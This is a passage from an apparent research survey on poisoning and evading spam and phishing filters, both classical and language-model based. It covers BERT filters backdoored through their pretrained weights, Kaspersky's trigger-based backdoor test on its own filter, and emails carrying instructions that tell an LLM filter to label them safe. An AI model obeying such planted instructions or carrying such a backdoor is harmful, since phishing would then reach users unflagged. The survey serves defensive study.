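The best-known results for both kinds of filter all involve Enron mail, which makes them look more comparable than they are.

| Filter | What the attacker controls | Harm measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes | 1% of the training messages, all very long | Ham misclassified | 36% |
| Support vector machine | Extra training messages, 3% of the clean mail, with their labels | Errors on all mail | 24%, up from 3% |
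| BERT, gradient penalty and embedding surgery | The pretrained weights | Triggered spam called ham | 57.8% |
| BERT, layerwise attack | The pretrained weights | Triggered spam called ham | 72.4% |
| BERT, layerwise attack, only Ling-Spam known | The pretrained weights | Triggered spam called ham | 32.2% |

The SpamBayes test used the TREC 2005 corpus, which is only partly Enron mail. The ideal version of the dictionary attack made SpamBayes fail completely.

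The flip rate is a percentage of the spam messages that carry the trigger, and the error rate is a percentage of all messages. If 1,000 live messages are half spam and the attacker puts a trigger in 20 of the spam messages, a flip rate of 72.4% lets about 14 of them through, while an error rate of 24% means 240 mistakes. The backdoor is not milder just because it causes fewer errors. The operator of the support vector machine would notice the damage within a day, but the 14 messages could be phishing aimed at the accounts department, and nothing else about the filter would look wrong.

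The attackers' methods differ just as much. A poisoning rate does not apply to the attacks on BERT because the operator's training mail is clean.

The same poison might not work on both kinds of filter. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so it would never process most of a 90,000-word dictionary message, and that limit alone would probably make the attack fail.

*A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) raised the question of whether poison written for SpamBayes would also work on spam filters built with other methods. No study seems to have tested the same poison on both a classical filter and a language-model filter yet, let alone with training and test mail from different sources. In the experiments with Ling-Spam as a stand-in, the attacker's mail differed from the operator's, but the operator fine-tuned and tested on the same corpus. These experiments show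 that a mismatch between the attacker's and operator's mail can reduce a backdoor's success by more than half, but not whether a filter that faces unfamiliar live mail is easier to poison.

Spam with a company's name added, as in *SpamDam*, would suit the missing experiment because the messages are of ordinary length, their labels are correct, and both kinds of filter can process them in full. A researcher could add the same 100 messages to Enron training mail for a support vector machine and for BERT, then count how many legitimate messages mentioning the company each filter blocks, both in Enron mail and in mail from another organisation.

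## Comparisons of both kinds of filter on altered messages

Most studies that attack classical and language-model filters side by side test evasion, not poisoning. These tests matter for poisoning because many filters later learn from mail they have classified. If an altered spam message reaches an inbox and nobody reports it, the operator may store it as ham, and the filter will learn the wrong label at the next retraining.

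### How a missed message becomes a wrong label

The numbers in this example are invented. A filter scores words as SpamBayes does and has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. None of them contains "passkey", so the word has a neutral score of 0.5. A spammer now sends 200 messages about passkeys. The filter stores each message under the verdict it gave, except when a recipient reports the message, which happens to 10% of those that reach inboxes.

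| | Weak evasion | Strong evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that reach an inbox | 40 | 180 |
| Reported, and stored as spam | 4 | 18 |
| Stored as ham in total | 36 | 162 |
| Stored as spam in total | 164 | 38 |
| Score of "passkey" after retraining | 0.81 | 0.20 |

After the strong evasion, the filter treats "passkey" as a sign of ham, so the next campaign gets through more easily, even if the spammer never thought about the training mail. The weak evasion makes the word a sign of spam instead, because the filter caught most of the copies and learned from those too.

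Let m be the share of the campaign's messages that the filter misses, and r the share of missed messages that recipients report. The word becomes a sign of ham roughly when m(1 − r) is more than one half. If r is 10%, the filter has to miss more than 56% of the campaign. The rewriting attacks described below have much lower miss rates, but a spammer can exceed this threshold by testing variants on their own account and sending only one that passes.

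If the operator deletes quarantined mail instead of training on it, even the weak evasion leaves 36 copies stored as ham and only 4 as spam, and the score drops to 0.11.

A language-model filter has the same problem if the operator fine-tunes it on its own verdicts. A prompted filter has it only if the operator saves delivered mail as examples for the prompt or a retrieval index.

### Which alterations should trouble which filter

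Adding harmless words to spam should mostly work against classical filters, which add up the evidence word by word, so enough harmless words can outweigh a sales pitch. A language model uses context and should be able to pick out the pitch. Tang and Li's inserted words did get spam past BERT and GPT-2, but probably because those models accept only short inputs.

Misspellings and invisible characters turn a known word into one that was absent from the training mail. A filter that counts whole words can then no longer use the word as a clue. A language model splits the altered word into fragments, and a large model may still recognise it because its pretraining text contained many misspellings. An operator can undo many of these changes before either kind of filter processes the message.

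When a language model rewrites a spam message, it replaces most of the wording but keeps the request. This should hurt classical filters most, since a filter built on a language model can classify the message by its request, such as a demand to confirm a password through a link. A model that has learned to associate a businesslike style with ham would also be vulnerable.

Prompt injection means putting instructions for the filter's model in the email, such as a command to label the message safe. It can work only on a filter that follows instructions. A naive Bayes filter scores the words of the command like any other words in the message.

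### Added words

At a 2004 conference, Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a mail sorter that uses naive Bayes. The first added random words without using feedback, and only 0.04% of the altered spam was delivered. The second used feedback about which messages had arrived. It worked, but he judged it impractical. According to *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filters, also doubted that innocent words could easily outweigh even one incriminating word such as "viagra".

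Lowd and Meek (2005) used mail from Hotmail to attack a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which is closely related to logistic regression. Their main result, as reported in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025), was that a fairly small number of well-chosen words could get about half of the blocked spam through. The 2025 paper also summarises a later study of text messages, in which adding a single word often reduced a naive Bayes filter's accuracy significantly. The altered messages also disrupted three other kinds of classical filter.

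One defence divides each message into segments and trains the filter on each one separately, so that a block of innocent text cannot dilute the rest. Hakim and colleagues use a similar principle to score messages by passage.

Hotoğlu and colleagues added a whole ham sentence to spam from Enron-Spam. Five of their six neural filters lost between 0.1 and 7.2 percentage points of accuracy, and the sixth, a convolutional network, fell from 99% to 59%. DistilBERT, the only pretrained model of the six, lost 5 points, so pretraining gave it no clear advantage in this test.

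### Changed letters and words

The same study covers changes to letters and words on Enron-Spam, SpamAssassin and TREC 2007. To choose which words to change, Hotoğlu and colleagues gave every word on its own to one of the filters, an LSTM, and recorded its spam score. They then altered the most telling words and ran the result through all six filters. These are the accuracies on Enron-Spam, in percent:

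| Filter | Unaltered | Extra letters | Words replaced by a blank token | Synonyms | Machine-written mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 96.3 | 45.6 |
| Fully connected network | 98.4 | 79.4 | 81.1 | 96.8 | 32.2 |
| Convolutional network | 98.9 | 77.1 | 88.8 | 97.1 | 39.5 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 79.9 | 76.3 | 97.4 | 39.8 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 97.2 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 96.6 | 39.6 |
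| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 63.7 | 55.4 | 93.8 | 71.0 |

The LSTM was bound to do badly, since the attack used its scores. DistilBERT did just as badly, although the attack was not designed for it. A transformer without pretraining did much better against extra letters. The preparation of the mail may partly explain DistilBERT's poor result. Hotoğlu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words and cut the remaining words to their stems, which left text quite unlike the text DistilBERT was pretrained on.

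These figures seem at odds with those in *SpaLLM-Guard*, in which GPT-4 and a fine-tuned Mixtral caught nearly all of the altered spam texts. Those models are far larger than DistilBERT, and the test contained no ham, so "language model" is too broad a category for predicting how well a filter handles misspellings. Hotoğlu and colleagues altered both spam and ham, although a spammer cannot alter ham, and they tested no classical filter.

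Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, tested classical detectors with and without a repair step that corrects spelling and splits run-together words. The detectors learned from phishing emails up to 2014 and Enron ham up to mid-2001. Most used Word2Vec or GloVe, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with.

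The attacks changed letters in about 500 phishing emails to make the detector classify them as legitimate. One attack succeeded against a logistic regression detector on 423 of the 438 emails it altered. After the researchers applied ordinary text cleaning to those 423 emails, the detector caught only 67. The same attack succeeded on 431 of 443 emails against the version trained with the repair step, but that version caught 406 of them after repair.

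That is a large improvement for a step that takes little extra work, but the attack searched only for changes that fooled the classifier without the spelling corrector, which was applied afterwards. An attacker who knew about the corrector could look for misspellings that survive it. Koh and colleagues' sanitisation experiments showed how much less effective a defence can become when the attacker plans for it.

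Repair also makes filters perform worse on ordinary mail. In a test on phishing from 2015 to 2024 and slightly later Enron ham, the best Word2Vec detector had an F1 of 86.6% without repair and 84.4% with it. With repair, the detector had scored 99.5% on held-back mail from the training period. Its precision and recall imply that its FPR rose from about 0.1% to 5.5%, even though all the ham came from one company and the gap in time was small.

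### Rewritten phishing

Once chatbots made it easy to rewrite spam, researchers began to study the filters people already used. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) examined how well SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, detects spam modified by a language model.

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of the two kinds of filter, testing three mail products, three classical detectors and five prompted language models. They had GPT-4o rewrite the phishing emails in a calmer, more professional tone, once from an instruction alone and once with three sample rewrites to imitate, and left the legitimate emails unchanged.

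All eleven detectors classified a set of 400 fraud emails and 400 legitimate ones. The printed recall figures mix up the two classes, so the table gives rates recalculated from the error counts, in percent:

| Detector | FPR | FNR, original | FNR, instruction only | FNR, with samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 3.3 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| SpamAssassin | 5.5 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| Proofpoint | 8.0 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
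| Naive Bayes | 6.3 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| Support vector machine | 5.3 | 2.5 | 14.3 | 20.5 |
| Logistic regression | 4.8 | 1.8 | 16.3 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 11.5 | 15.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 19.0 | 22.3 |

Every detector did worse on rewritten messages. GPT-4o, Claude and Llama missed about half as much of the rewritten phishing as the classical detectors and wrongly flagged less legitimate mail, so different thresholds cannot explain their lead. But choosing a language model does not guarantee better detection, since Gemini missed more than any classical detector. Proofpoint missed the least but had the highest false positive rate.

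The classical detectors did worse on a second set, built from the Nazario phishing collection, where they missed 23% to 30% of the phishing rewritten with samples. They had been trained only on the original, cruder emails. The messages were also at most 650 characters long, which gives a word-based filter few words to use. The researchers tested the mail products by sending old emails from their own accounts, so the results are weak evidence of how those products would treat a real campaign with its own senders and links.

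Afane and colleagues then retrained the classical detectors on a mixture of original and rewritten phishing. The detectors' accuracy on rewritten phishing rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, and the support vector machine reached 94.4%. A detector that has learned to suspect polite account notices may well flag more real ones, but this test could not have shown that because it contained no legitimate mail.

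Some later papers repeat these results in a way that makes them look like new evidence. Thapa, Chahal and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era*, state in their abstract that rewriting degrades both kinds of detector, but the figures supporting this claim come from Afane and colleagues. The experiment by Thapa, Chahal and colleagues used unaltered mail from TREC 2007 and Enron-Spam. Classical detectors classified 95% to 98% of it correctly, and small prompted language models 49% to 81%. The language models were quantised, meaning their weights had been rounded to save memory.

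That comparison heavily favours the classical detectors, because they had trained on mail from the same two corpora, while the language models had no examples. The language models were also asked whether each message was phishing or a scam, but the labels mark spam, and much spam is neither.

### Why results on rewriting disagree

One of Kulal and colleagues' classical detectors, a small neural network using Word2Vec, caught all 88 phishing emails that ChatGPT and Llama had written for the study. Thapa and colleagues cite a study by Greco's team in which a support vector machine reached 99.2% on machine-written phishing. The attacks and training data in these studies differed from Afane's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

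Kulal and colleagues asked for emails that impersonate well-known brands and contain misleading links, and picked the 88 most convincing out of about 300. Such emails keep many of the usual signs of phishing, which Afane and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove. Detection also depended on the features, as logistic regression caught 92% of the 88 emails with Word2Vec but only 73% with TF-IDF, which the researchers had limited to 100 terms. The 88 emails came with no legitimate mail, so this test could not measure false positives. The detector that caught all 88 had an FPR of about 5.5% on later mail.

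Five of the six filters in Hotoğlu and colleagues' table classified fewer than half of the machine-written messages correctly. GPT-3.5 had written both the spam and the ham from scratch, and the filters had learned only from Enron-Spam. This is closer to a test of dataset shift than of evasion, since both the ham and the spam differed from the training mail. The sixth filter, DistilBERT, got 71% right, which suggests that pretraining helps with new mail, but the evidence is limited to one model and 1,000 messages.

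Rewriting therefore seems to work well against a classical detector trained only on older, cruder phishing, and much less well once the training mail includes rewritten examples. The size of the difference is hard to judge because none of these studies set every detector to the same false-positive rate (FPR) before counting misses. Hakim and colleagues did use a common FPR target, and with phishing-only scoring, language-model embeddings held up far better than TF-IDF when the phishing changed to machine-written messages.

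### Instructions to the filter's model

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested prompted filters with a framework called LLM-PEA. On 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, accuracy was 95% for GPT-4o, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 88% for Grok-3. All three models are now well behind the best ones.

For the rewriting test, they took phishing emails that all three models had caught and had GPT-4o improve the grammar and tone, which left 189 usable messages. They then added six different instructions to each of these, such as a false note from an administrator. In a separate test, they put one instruction into the 1,000 original phishing emails. The shares of phishing that the models called safe were, in percent:

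| Alteration | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 4.2 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| Rewriting and an instruction | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Instruction in the original email | 4.2 | 1.3 | 12.3 |

Adding an instruction to rewritten phishing made GPT-4o and Claude more likely to catch it. Claude missed 33 of the 1,134 messages, when it would have missed about 144 if the instructions had made no difference. This is probably because an email telling its reader to classify it as safe is itself suspicious. Only Grok became slightly easier to fool. Its 12.3% in the last row may also include phishing it would have missed without the instruction, because that test did not exclude such emails.

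Hasan and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed 10% to 40% of the time. Their results don't support this, since most of the rates in their table are below 5% and none reaches 13%. The study's higher figures are false positive rates on legitimate mail translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude flagged 2.4% of the English originals and 24.1% of the translations on average, while Grok's rate rose from 24.1% to 43.3%. For an operator whose users write in those languages, this shift would do more harm than any of the attacks.

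The operator's prompt can matter as much as the attacker's text. On a sample with 10% phishing, Grok's F1 was 0.69 with a short question and 0.46 with a prompt that listed warning signs. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that language-model agents handling email can fail more than 97% of the time when their standing instructions are valid in form but optimised to cause failure. A spammer doesn't normally control those instructions, but an operator who changes them without testing could accidentally do similar damage.

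### Evasion results and poisoning

A filter can do well on all of these tests and still be easy to poison. A BERT filter with a backdoor could pass them all, because none of the altered messages contains the backdoor's trigger.

A filter that resists evasion stores fewer spam messages as ham, which slows the loop from missed spam to mislabelled training mail. It gives no protection against an attacker who doesn't mind the messages being caught. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes and the *SpamDam* attack that adds a company's name to real spam both work when the poison messages are correctly labelled as spam, so a more accurate filter would only label them that way more reliably.

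Afane and colleagues came closest to testing the connection when they retrained detectors on rewritten phishing messages, but they labeled every message correctly. The missing experiment would save each altered message under the label the filter gave it, retrain the filter on those labels, and measure how much of the next campaign gets through.

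## Reports from operators of mail systems

The clearest account of attempted poisoning outside the laboratory comes from Google. In *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), Google's head of anti-abuse research wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four such large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

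### False reports to Gmail

*The War Against Spam*, by three other Google employees (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen), describes how Gmail used these reports. Each click on "Report Spam" or "Not Spam" counted towards the reputation of the sender's IP address and domain. If a sender's reputation was very low, Gmail immediately labelled their messages as spam. Gmail also learned classification rules that relied heavily on the reports. A false "not spam" report could therefore help a spammer both by improving the reputation of the spammer's servers and by changing the rules.

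The campaigns were poisoning attempts because they put wrong labels into the training data. They went further than Nelson and colleagues' attacks on SpamBayes, in which every attack message entered training as spam. Spammers can presumably get spam labelled as ham at Gmail by sending it to accounts they control and clicking "Not Spam".

Bursztein does not state what share of the training data the false reports made up, or whether they helped any spam get delivered. The campaigns therefore show only that spammers thought poisoning was worth trying. Gmail also combined sender reputation, a linear classifier, a neural network and other methods, so corrupting one of them would not necessarily change how Gmail classified a message.

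Bursztein also warns that attackers will report legitimate content as abusive, for instance to harm a competitor. In his main example, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. He gives no case of someone blocking a rival's email with false spam reports.

Honest users can corrupt the training data by not reporting spam. Taylor and colleagues warn that if fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies may enter training as ham. Google tried to reduce this problem by using several rules of thumb to choose training messages. Its filter also had to learn quickly from few examples, because the source and content of a phishing campaign can change every hour. That leaves little time to check whether the reports are genuine.

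### Giving some reports less weight

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. In an invented example, 20,000 honest users each report a campaign once as spam, and a spammer files 100,000 "not spam" reports. The next table shows the spammer's share of the total weight under three ways of counting.

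| How the provider counts reports | 200 accounts, 500 reports each | 20,000 accounts, 5 reports each |
|---|---|---|
| All reports equally | 83% | 83% |
| An account's nth report counts 1/n | 6% | 70% |
| The same, but accounts with no good record count 1% as much | 0.1% | 2% |

Reducing the weight of repeated reports works well against a few very active accounts, but not against a spammer with thousands of accounts. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers who created thousands of accounts and got people to solve the CAPTCHAs, and Bursztein describes forums where criminals routinely buy and sell accounts. A provider therefore also needs to consider each account's history. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposes a system that bases trust in users on their past reporting, to detect spam campaigns early without being vulnerable to malicious users.

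A spammer can still hijack an old account, or build up a good record by reporting other people's spam correctly. The provider also needs a way to decide which past reports were right. If it compares them with its own filter's verdicts, the first users to report a new kind of spam will look unreliable.

Honest users also disagree about which messages are spam. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) studies messages, such as newsletters, that some users reasonably consider spam and others want. Even an ideal filter will do badly on these unless it accounts for each user's preferences. A reputation system that lowers users' scores for disagreeing with the majority would wrongly penalize people with unusual tastes.

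Providers can also choose which messages people label. The patent *Feedback loop for spam prevention* describes polling selected users about a selection of their incoming mail, including messages the existing filter considers spam. A spammer with a few accounts in the poll could still give false labels, but could not choose to use them all on one campaign. The patent does not show that any provider uses this design.

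The security company Cloudflare says it relies less on user reports. It uses large language models to find new wording in malicious sales emails, then feeds newly observed messages into a smaller specialised model. This should make false reports less useful to attackers, but the messages fed to the model still come from them.

### How much mislabelling filters can tolerate

A provider can't remove every wrong label, so its filters have to learn from some mislabelled mail. *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (Sculley and Cormack, 2008) tested filters with both artificial and real labelling errors. Both kinds substantially harmed the filters' performance, and the real errors seemed to do more harm. Several remedies helped, but none brought the filters close to the performance of those trained on perfect labels.

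In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) argued that errors in the test labels caused part of this apparent harm. A filter that correctly ignores a wrong training label can be scored as wrong if the test label is also wrong.

They used 80,476 messages from the TREC 2005 corpus, which members of the public had labelled for a web project called SpamOrHam. About 6.7% of these labels were wrong by the standard of the corpus's own labels. Cormack and Kołcz trained 17 filters on the public's labels and measured the errors in two ways, first against the combined verdict of all the filters and then against the corpus's labels. These are some of the results, with each threshold set so that the FPR and FNR are equal:

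| Filter | Error by the combined verdict | Error by the corpus's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, adjusted for noise | 0.85% | 1.82% |
| Logistic regression, slower learning | 1.26% | 2.13% |
| Bogofilter | 2.01% | 2.88% |
| Naive Bayes | 3.60% | 4.62% |
| Logistic regression, usual settings | 3.61% | 4.27% |
| Support vector machine, usual settings | 5.37% | 5.99% |

The support vector machine was either the best or the worst filter, depending on a setting that controls how closely it fits the training labels. With the usual setting, it learned many of the public's mistakes. The combined verdict may overstate the filters' accuracy, since they helped to produce it, but the adjusted support vector machine also ranked first when scored against the corpus's labels. For comparison, logistic regression trained on accurate labels has an error rate below 0.5% on this corpus.

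These filters tolerated errors by people who were trying to label mail correctly. Coordinated false reports concentrate the errors on fewer messages. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 training messages belong to one spam campaign. If users mislabel 5% of all messages at random, about 50 copies of the campaign get the wrong label and 950 are still labelled as spam. A spammer who gets all 1,000 copies labelled as ham changes only 1% of the labels, but leaves the filter no correctly labelled copy to learn from.

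*Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, by Cormack and Mojdeh, shows how much the pattern of labeling errors matters. They trained personal filters on the verdicts of a commercial filter, with no labels from people. The commercial filter missed 6.64% of the spam in the CEAS 2008 mail. At the same false positive rate, naive Bayes trained on its verdicts missed 0.29%, while logistic regression missed 5.98%. The commercial filter's errors were mostly random noise to naive Bayes, which averaged them out, but logistic regression learned to reproduce them.

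On one person's private mail, SpamAssassin missed 16.7% of the spam, while filters trained on its labels missed more: 18.9% for naive Bayes and 31.4% for logistic regression. Cormack and Mojdeh had expected pattern-based rules like SpamAssassin's to produce worse training labels, because a filter can learn the rules' mistakes more easily.

### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

The security company Kaspersky also trains one filter on another's verdicts, and its researchers tested how an outsider could exploit this. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on the company's research site Securelist, describes the test. The target was DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds suspicious emails until the main anti-spam system has had time to update its rules and scan them again.

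DeepQuarantine's features are the order of a message's technical headers, the message's ID and the name of the program that sent it. It does not use the message's text. Kaspersky collects these headers and the main system's verdict from customers who agree to share data, and uses the verdict as the training label. This gives an attacker a way to poison the training data, because the main system can judge a message by its text while DeepQuarantine learns only from the headers.

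In the scenario, the attacker wants a rival company's mail quarantined. They copy the style of the rival's headers, add obvious spam, such as a known phishing link, to the body, and send the messages to Kaspersky's customers. The main system correctly labels the messages as spam, and DeepQuarantine learns to associate the rival's headers with spam. The attack has the same aim as the focused attack on SpamBayes, but it affects all of the company's mail instead of one expected email.

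The researchers did not send these messages to customers. They added imitation headers labelled "spam" to samples of the training and test data, in amounts from 0.1% to 10%, and trained the model on the result. This was data poisoning, although they changed only copies of the data and not the live system. They tried three versions:

- With the rival's domain and an otherwise random message ID, the model became strongly inclined to quarantine the rival's real mail at about 5% poison.
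- With a timestamp in the message ID that matched the new model's release date, 0.1% was enough to shift the model. The timestamp acted as the trigger of a backdoor.
- With a timestamp one year later, the backdoor left no trace in the tests before release.

None of this noticeably changed the model's precision or recall, partly because the researchers had poisoned the test data in the same proportion, so classifying the planted headers as spam counted as correct. This setup is realistic because Kaspersky's training and test data come from the same stream, so a test set from that stream can't be trusted to reveal an attack.

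In a training set of 100 million emails, poisoning 5% would take 5 million messages, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably detect. The backdoor would take 100,000 if the required share stayed the same in larger training sets. The researchers varied the share of poison but not the size of the training set, so they did not test this. Souly and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for a rare trigger hardly grew with the amount of clean data, so 100,000 may be an overestimate.

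The researchers warn that the attack could cut off all mail between the victim and Kaspersky's customers. But they also say that DeepQuarantine delivers a message if it passes the second scan, so the more likely harm is delay.

### A check before each release

Kaspersky's main remedy was a new test that compares the scores the old and new models give to legitimate mail. Standard statistical tests had either reported a difference between any two clean models or, with smaller samples, missed the few messages from the victim. The researchers chose the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For scores between 0 and 1 it is

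$$W = \int_0^1 \left|F_{\text{old}}(s) - F_{\text{new}}(s)\right| ds,$$

where F(s) is the share of ham with a score of at most s. If the victim sends 0.1% of all ham and the attack raises its scores from 0.1 to 0.9, with no other changes, the distance is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008.

The researchers compared models trained on clean data from different periods to learn how large a distance is normal. Their test detected the first two attacks without raising false alarms about ordinary updates. It could not detect the delayed attack, for which they recommend searching the training data for possible triggers.

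Concept drift limits this defence. In the example above, the attack's 0.0008 stands out if ordinary changes in mail move the distance by 0.0003 from one model to the next, but not if they move it by 0.002. Similarly, the researchers point out that nobody knows how long a fixed benchmark of trusted mail will stay representative.

### Machine-written spam

The largest measured change in recent spam is the growing share written by language models. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) examines hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. It estimates that, by April 2025, language models wrote at least 51% of the spam and at least 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get money.

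Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a model wrote a given email. The researchers ran three detectors of machine-written text and calibrated them on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written, and on a varied set of emails that the researchers had generated themselves. The published figures come from the most precise detector, so they are cautious estimates.

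All three detectors showed an increase in AI-generated email after ChatGPT's release. Greenberg reports in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* that the AI-generated share of spam rose continually until early 2024, jumped in March 2024 and fluctuated from July.

The calibration has the weakness that Hakim and colleagues found in phishing detectors. A threshold that rarely flags human writing from 2022 may flag more human writing from 2025 if people's style has changed. The sample also contains only mail that Barracuda caught, so if machine-written spam evades detection more often than human-written spam, its true share is higher. Other vendors' figures vary widely. *SoK* (2025), a review of machine-written phishing, cites an estimate by KnowBe4 that 82% of phishing emails involve language models, but "phishing" and "involve" may not match the categories in Hao's study.

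The change is dataset shift for any filter trained on older spam. It may also be evasion, depending on why spammers use the models. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use them to remove typos and grammatical errors and have not changed their strategies. The study found that attackers also generate several versions of the same message, which makes copies harder to match. Neither practice is poisoning unless a filter later trains on the messages with wrong labels.

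Spam has also moved out of the message text. SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally* reports that 70% of malicious PDFs in Barracuda's 2026 threat report contained QR codes leading to phishing sites. The threat report covers more than 3.1 billion emails from January 2026, according to Itdaily's *AI and phishing-as-a-service drive email attacks upward in 2026*. A filter trained on message bodies in Enron-Spam cannot read a link inside a picture in an attachment.

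### Invisible characters and hidden text

In September 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that phishers were using invisible Unicode characters, already known as a way to hide instructions for AI models, to disguise words from email filters (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026, *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*). The recipient still sees the ordinary words. An operator can counter much of this evasion by removing the invisible characters before the filter processes the message.

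Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (July 2026) describes a phishing campaign that hides whole passages of harmless text in emails, where only the filter would process them. The company detected more than a million of these emails between April and July. They offered expiring rewards, points or gift cards, and the hidden passages included stories and project notes full of words like "puppy", "training" and "book".

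The senders used several methods at once, so the text would stay hidden even if one failed. They cropped the visible area to nothing, set the line height to zero and moved the first line almost 10,000 pixels off the screen. Phishers also split suspicious phrases by inserting random letters with a font size of zero. The recipient sees "Your password expired", but a filter that searches the source code for that phrase won't find it.

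Spammers have long padded their emails with innocent words, and hiding those words makes the padding much more effective because the email no longer has to stay readable. Barracuda gives the example of a 20-word link inside an invisible story of 400 words. A language-model filter may be vulnerable too, since it often processes the source code without information about which parts the recipient will see. Bursztein described an earlier version at Gmail, in which a spammer put reputable web domains in a part of the email that Gmail did not display.

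The combination of visible phishing and hidden text that Barracuda calls a "poisoned payload" is an evasion technique, because it targets filters that are already trained. Like other padded spam, it could also poison a filter that later trains on the full source of the caught messages and learns "puppy" and "book" as signs of spam. Training only on the text that recipients can see would prevent this poisoning and also defeat the evasion.

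The million emails are those Barracuda detected. The company does not report how many others got through, or how language-model filters compared with classical ones on the same messages. It also sells protection against hidden text, so its claim that the technique confuses AI filters needs support from tests that report error rates.

### Laboratory attackers and real ones

Operators have confirmed some of the powers that experiments give an attacker, but not others:

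| What the attacker can do | What operators report |
|---|---|
| Disguise spam from a trained filter | Common, including the 2026 campaigns |
| Test which messages get delivered | Taylor and colleagues mention spammers who do this regularly |
| Get spam labelled as ham | Mass false reports to Gmail, with unknown effect |
| Get messages that resemble a victim's mail labelled as spam | Kaspersky's test on its own data |
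| Control a given share of the training mail, such as 1% | No share published for a real attack |
| Know the private training data and learning method | Kaspersky's own researchers only |
| Alter pretrained weights, prompt examples or a retrieval index | No case in these reports |

The gaps in the right-hand column are weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Google noticed the Gmail campaigns because they were large. A few hundred well-placed reports from old accounts might look like ordinary disagreement between users, and a company whose mail goes to quarantine may blame a bad filter. An operator that discovers a successful attack has good reason to keep quiet, because publishing the details could embarrass it and help the next attacker.

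Spammers may also prefer evasion to poisoning. A disguised message can work the same day, and the sender can check whether it arrived by mailing it to their own account. Poisoning works only if the planted labels survive the provider's checks, and only after the filter retrains, by which time a campaign that changes every hour may be over.
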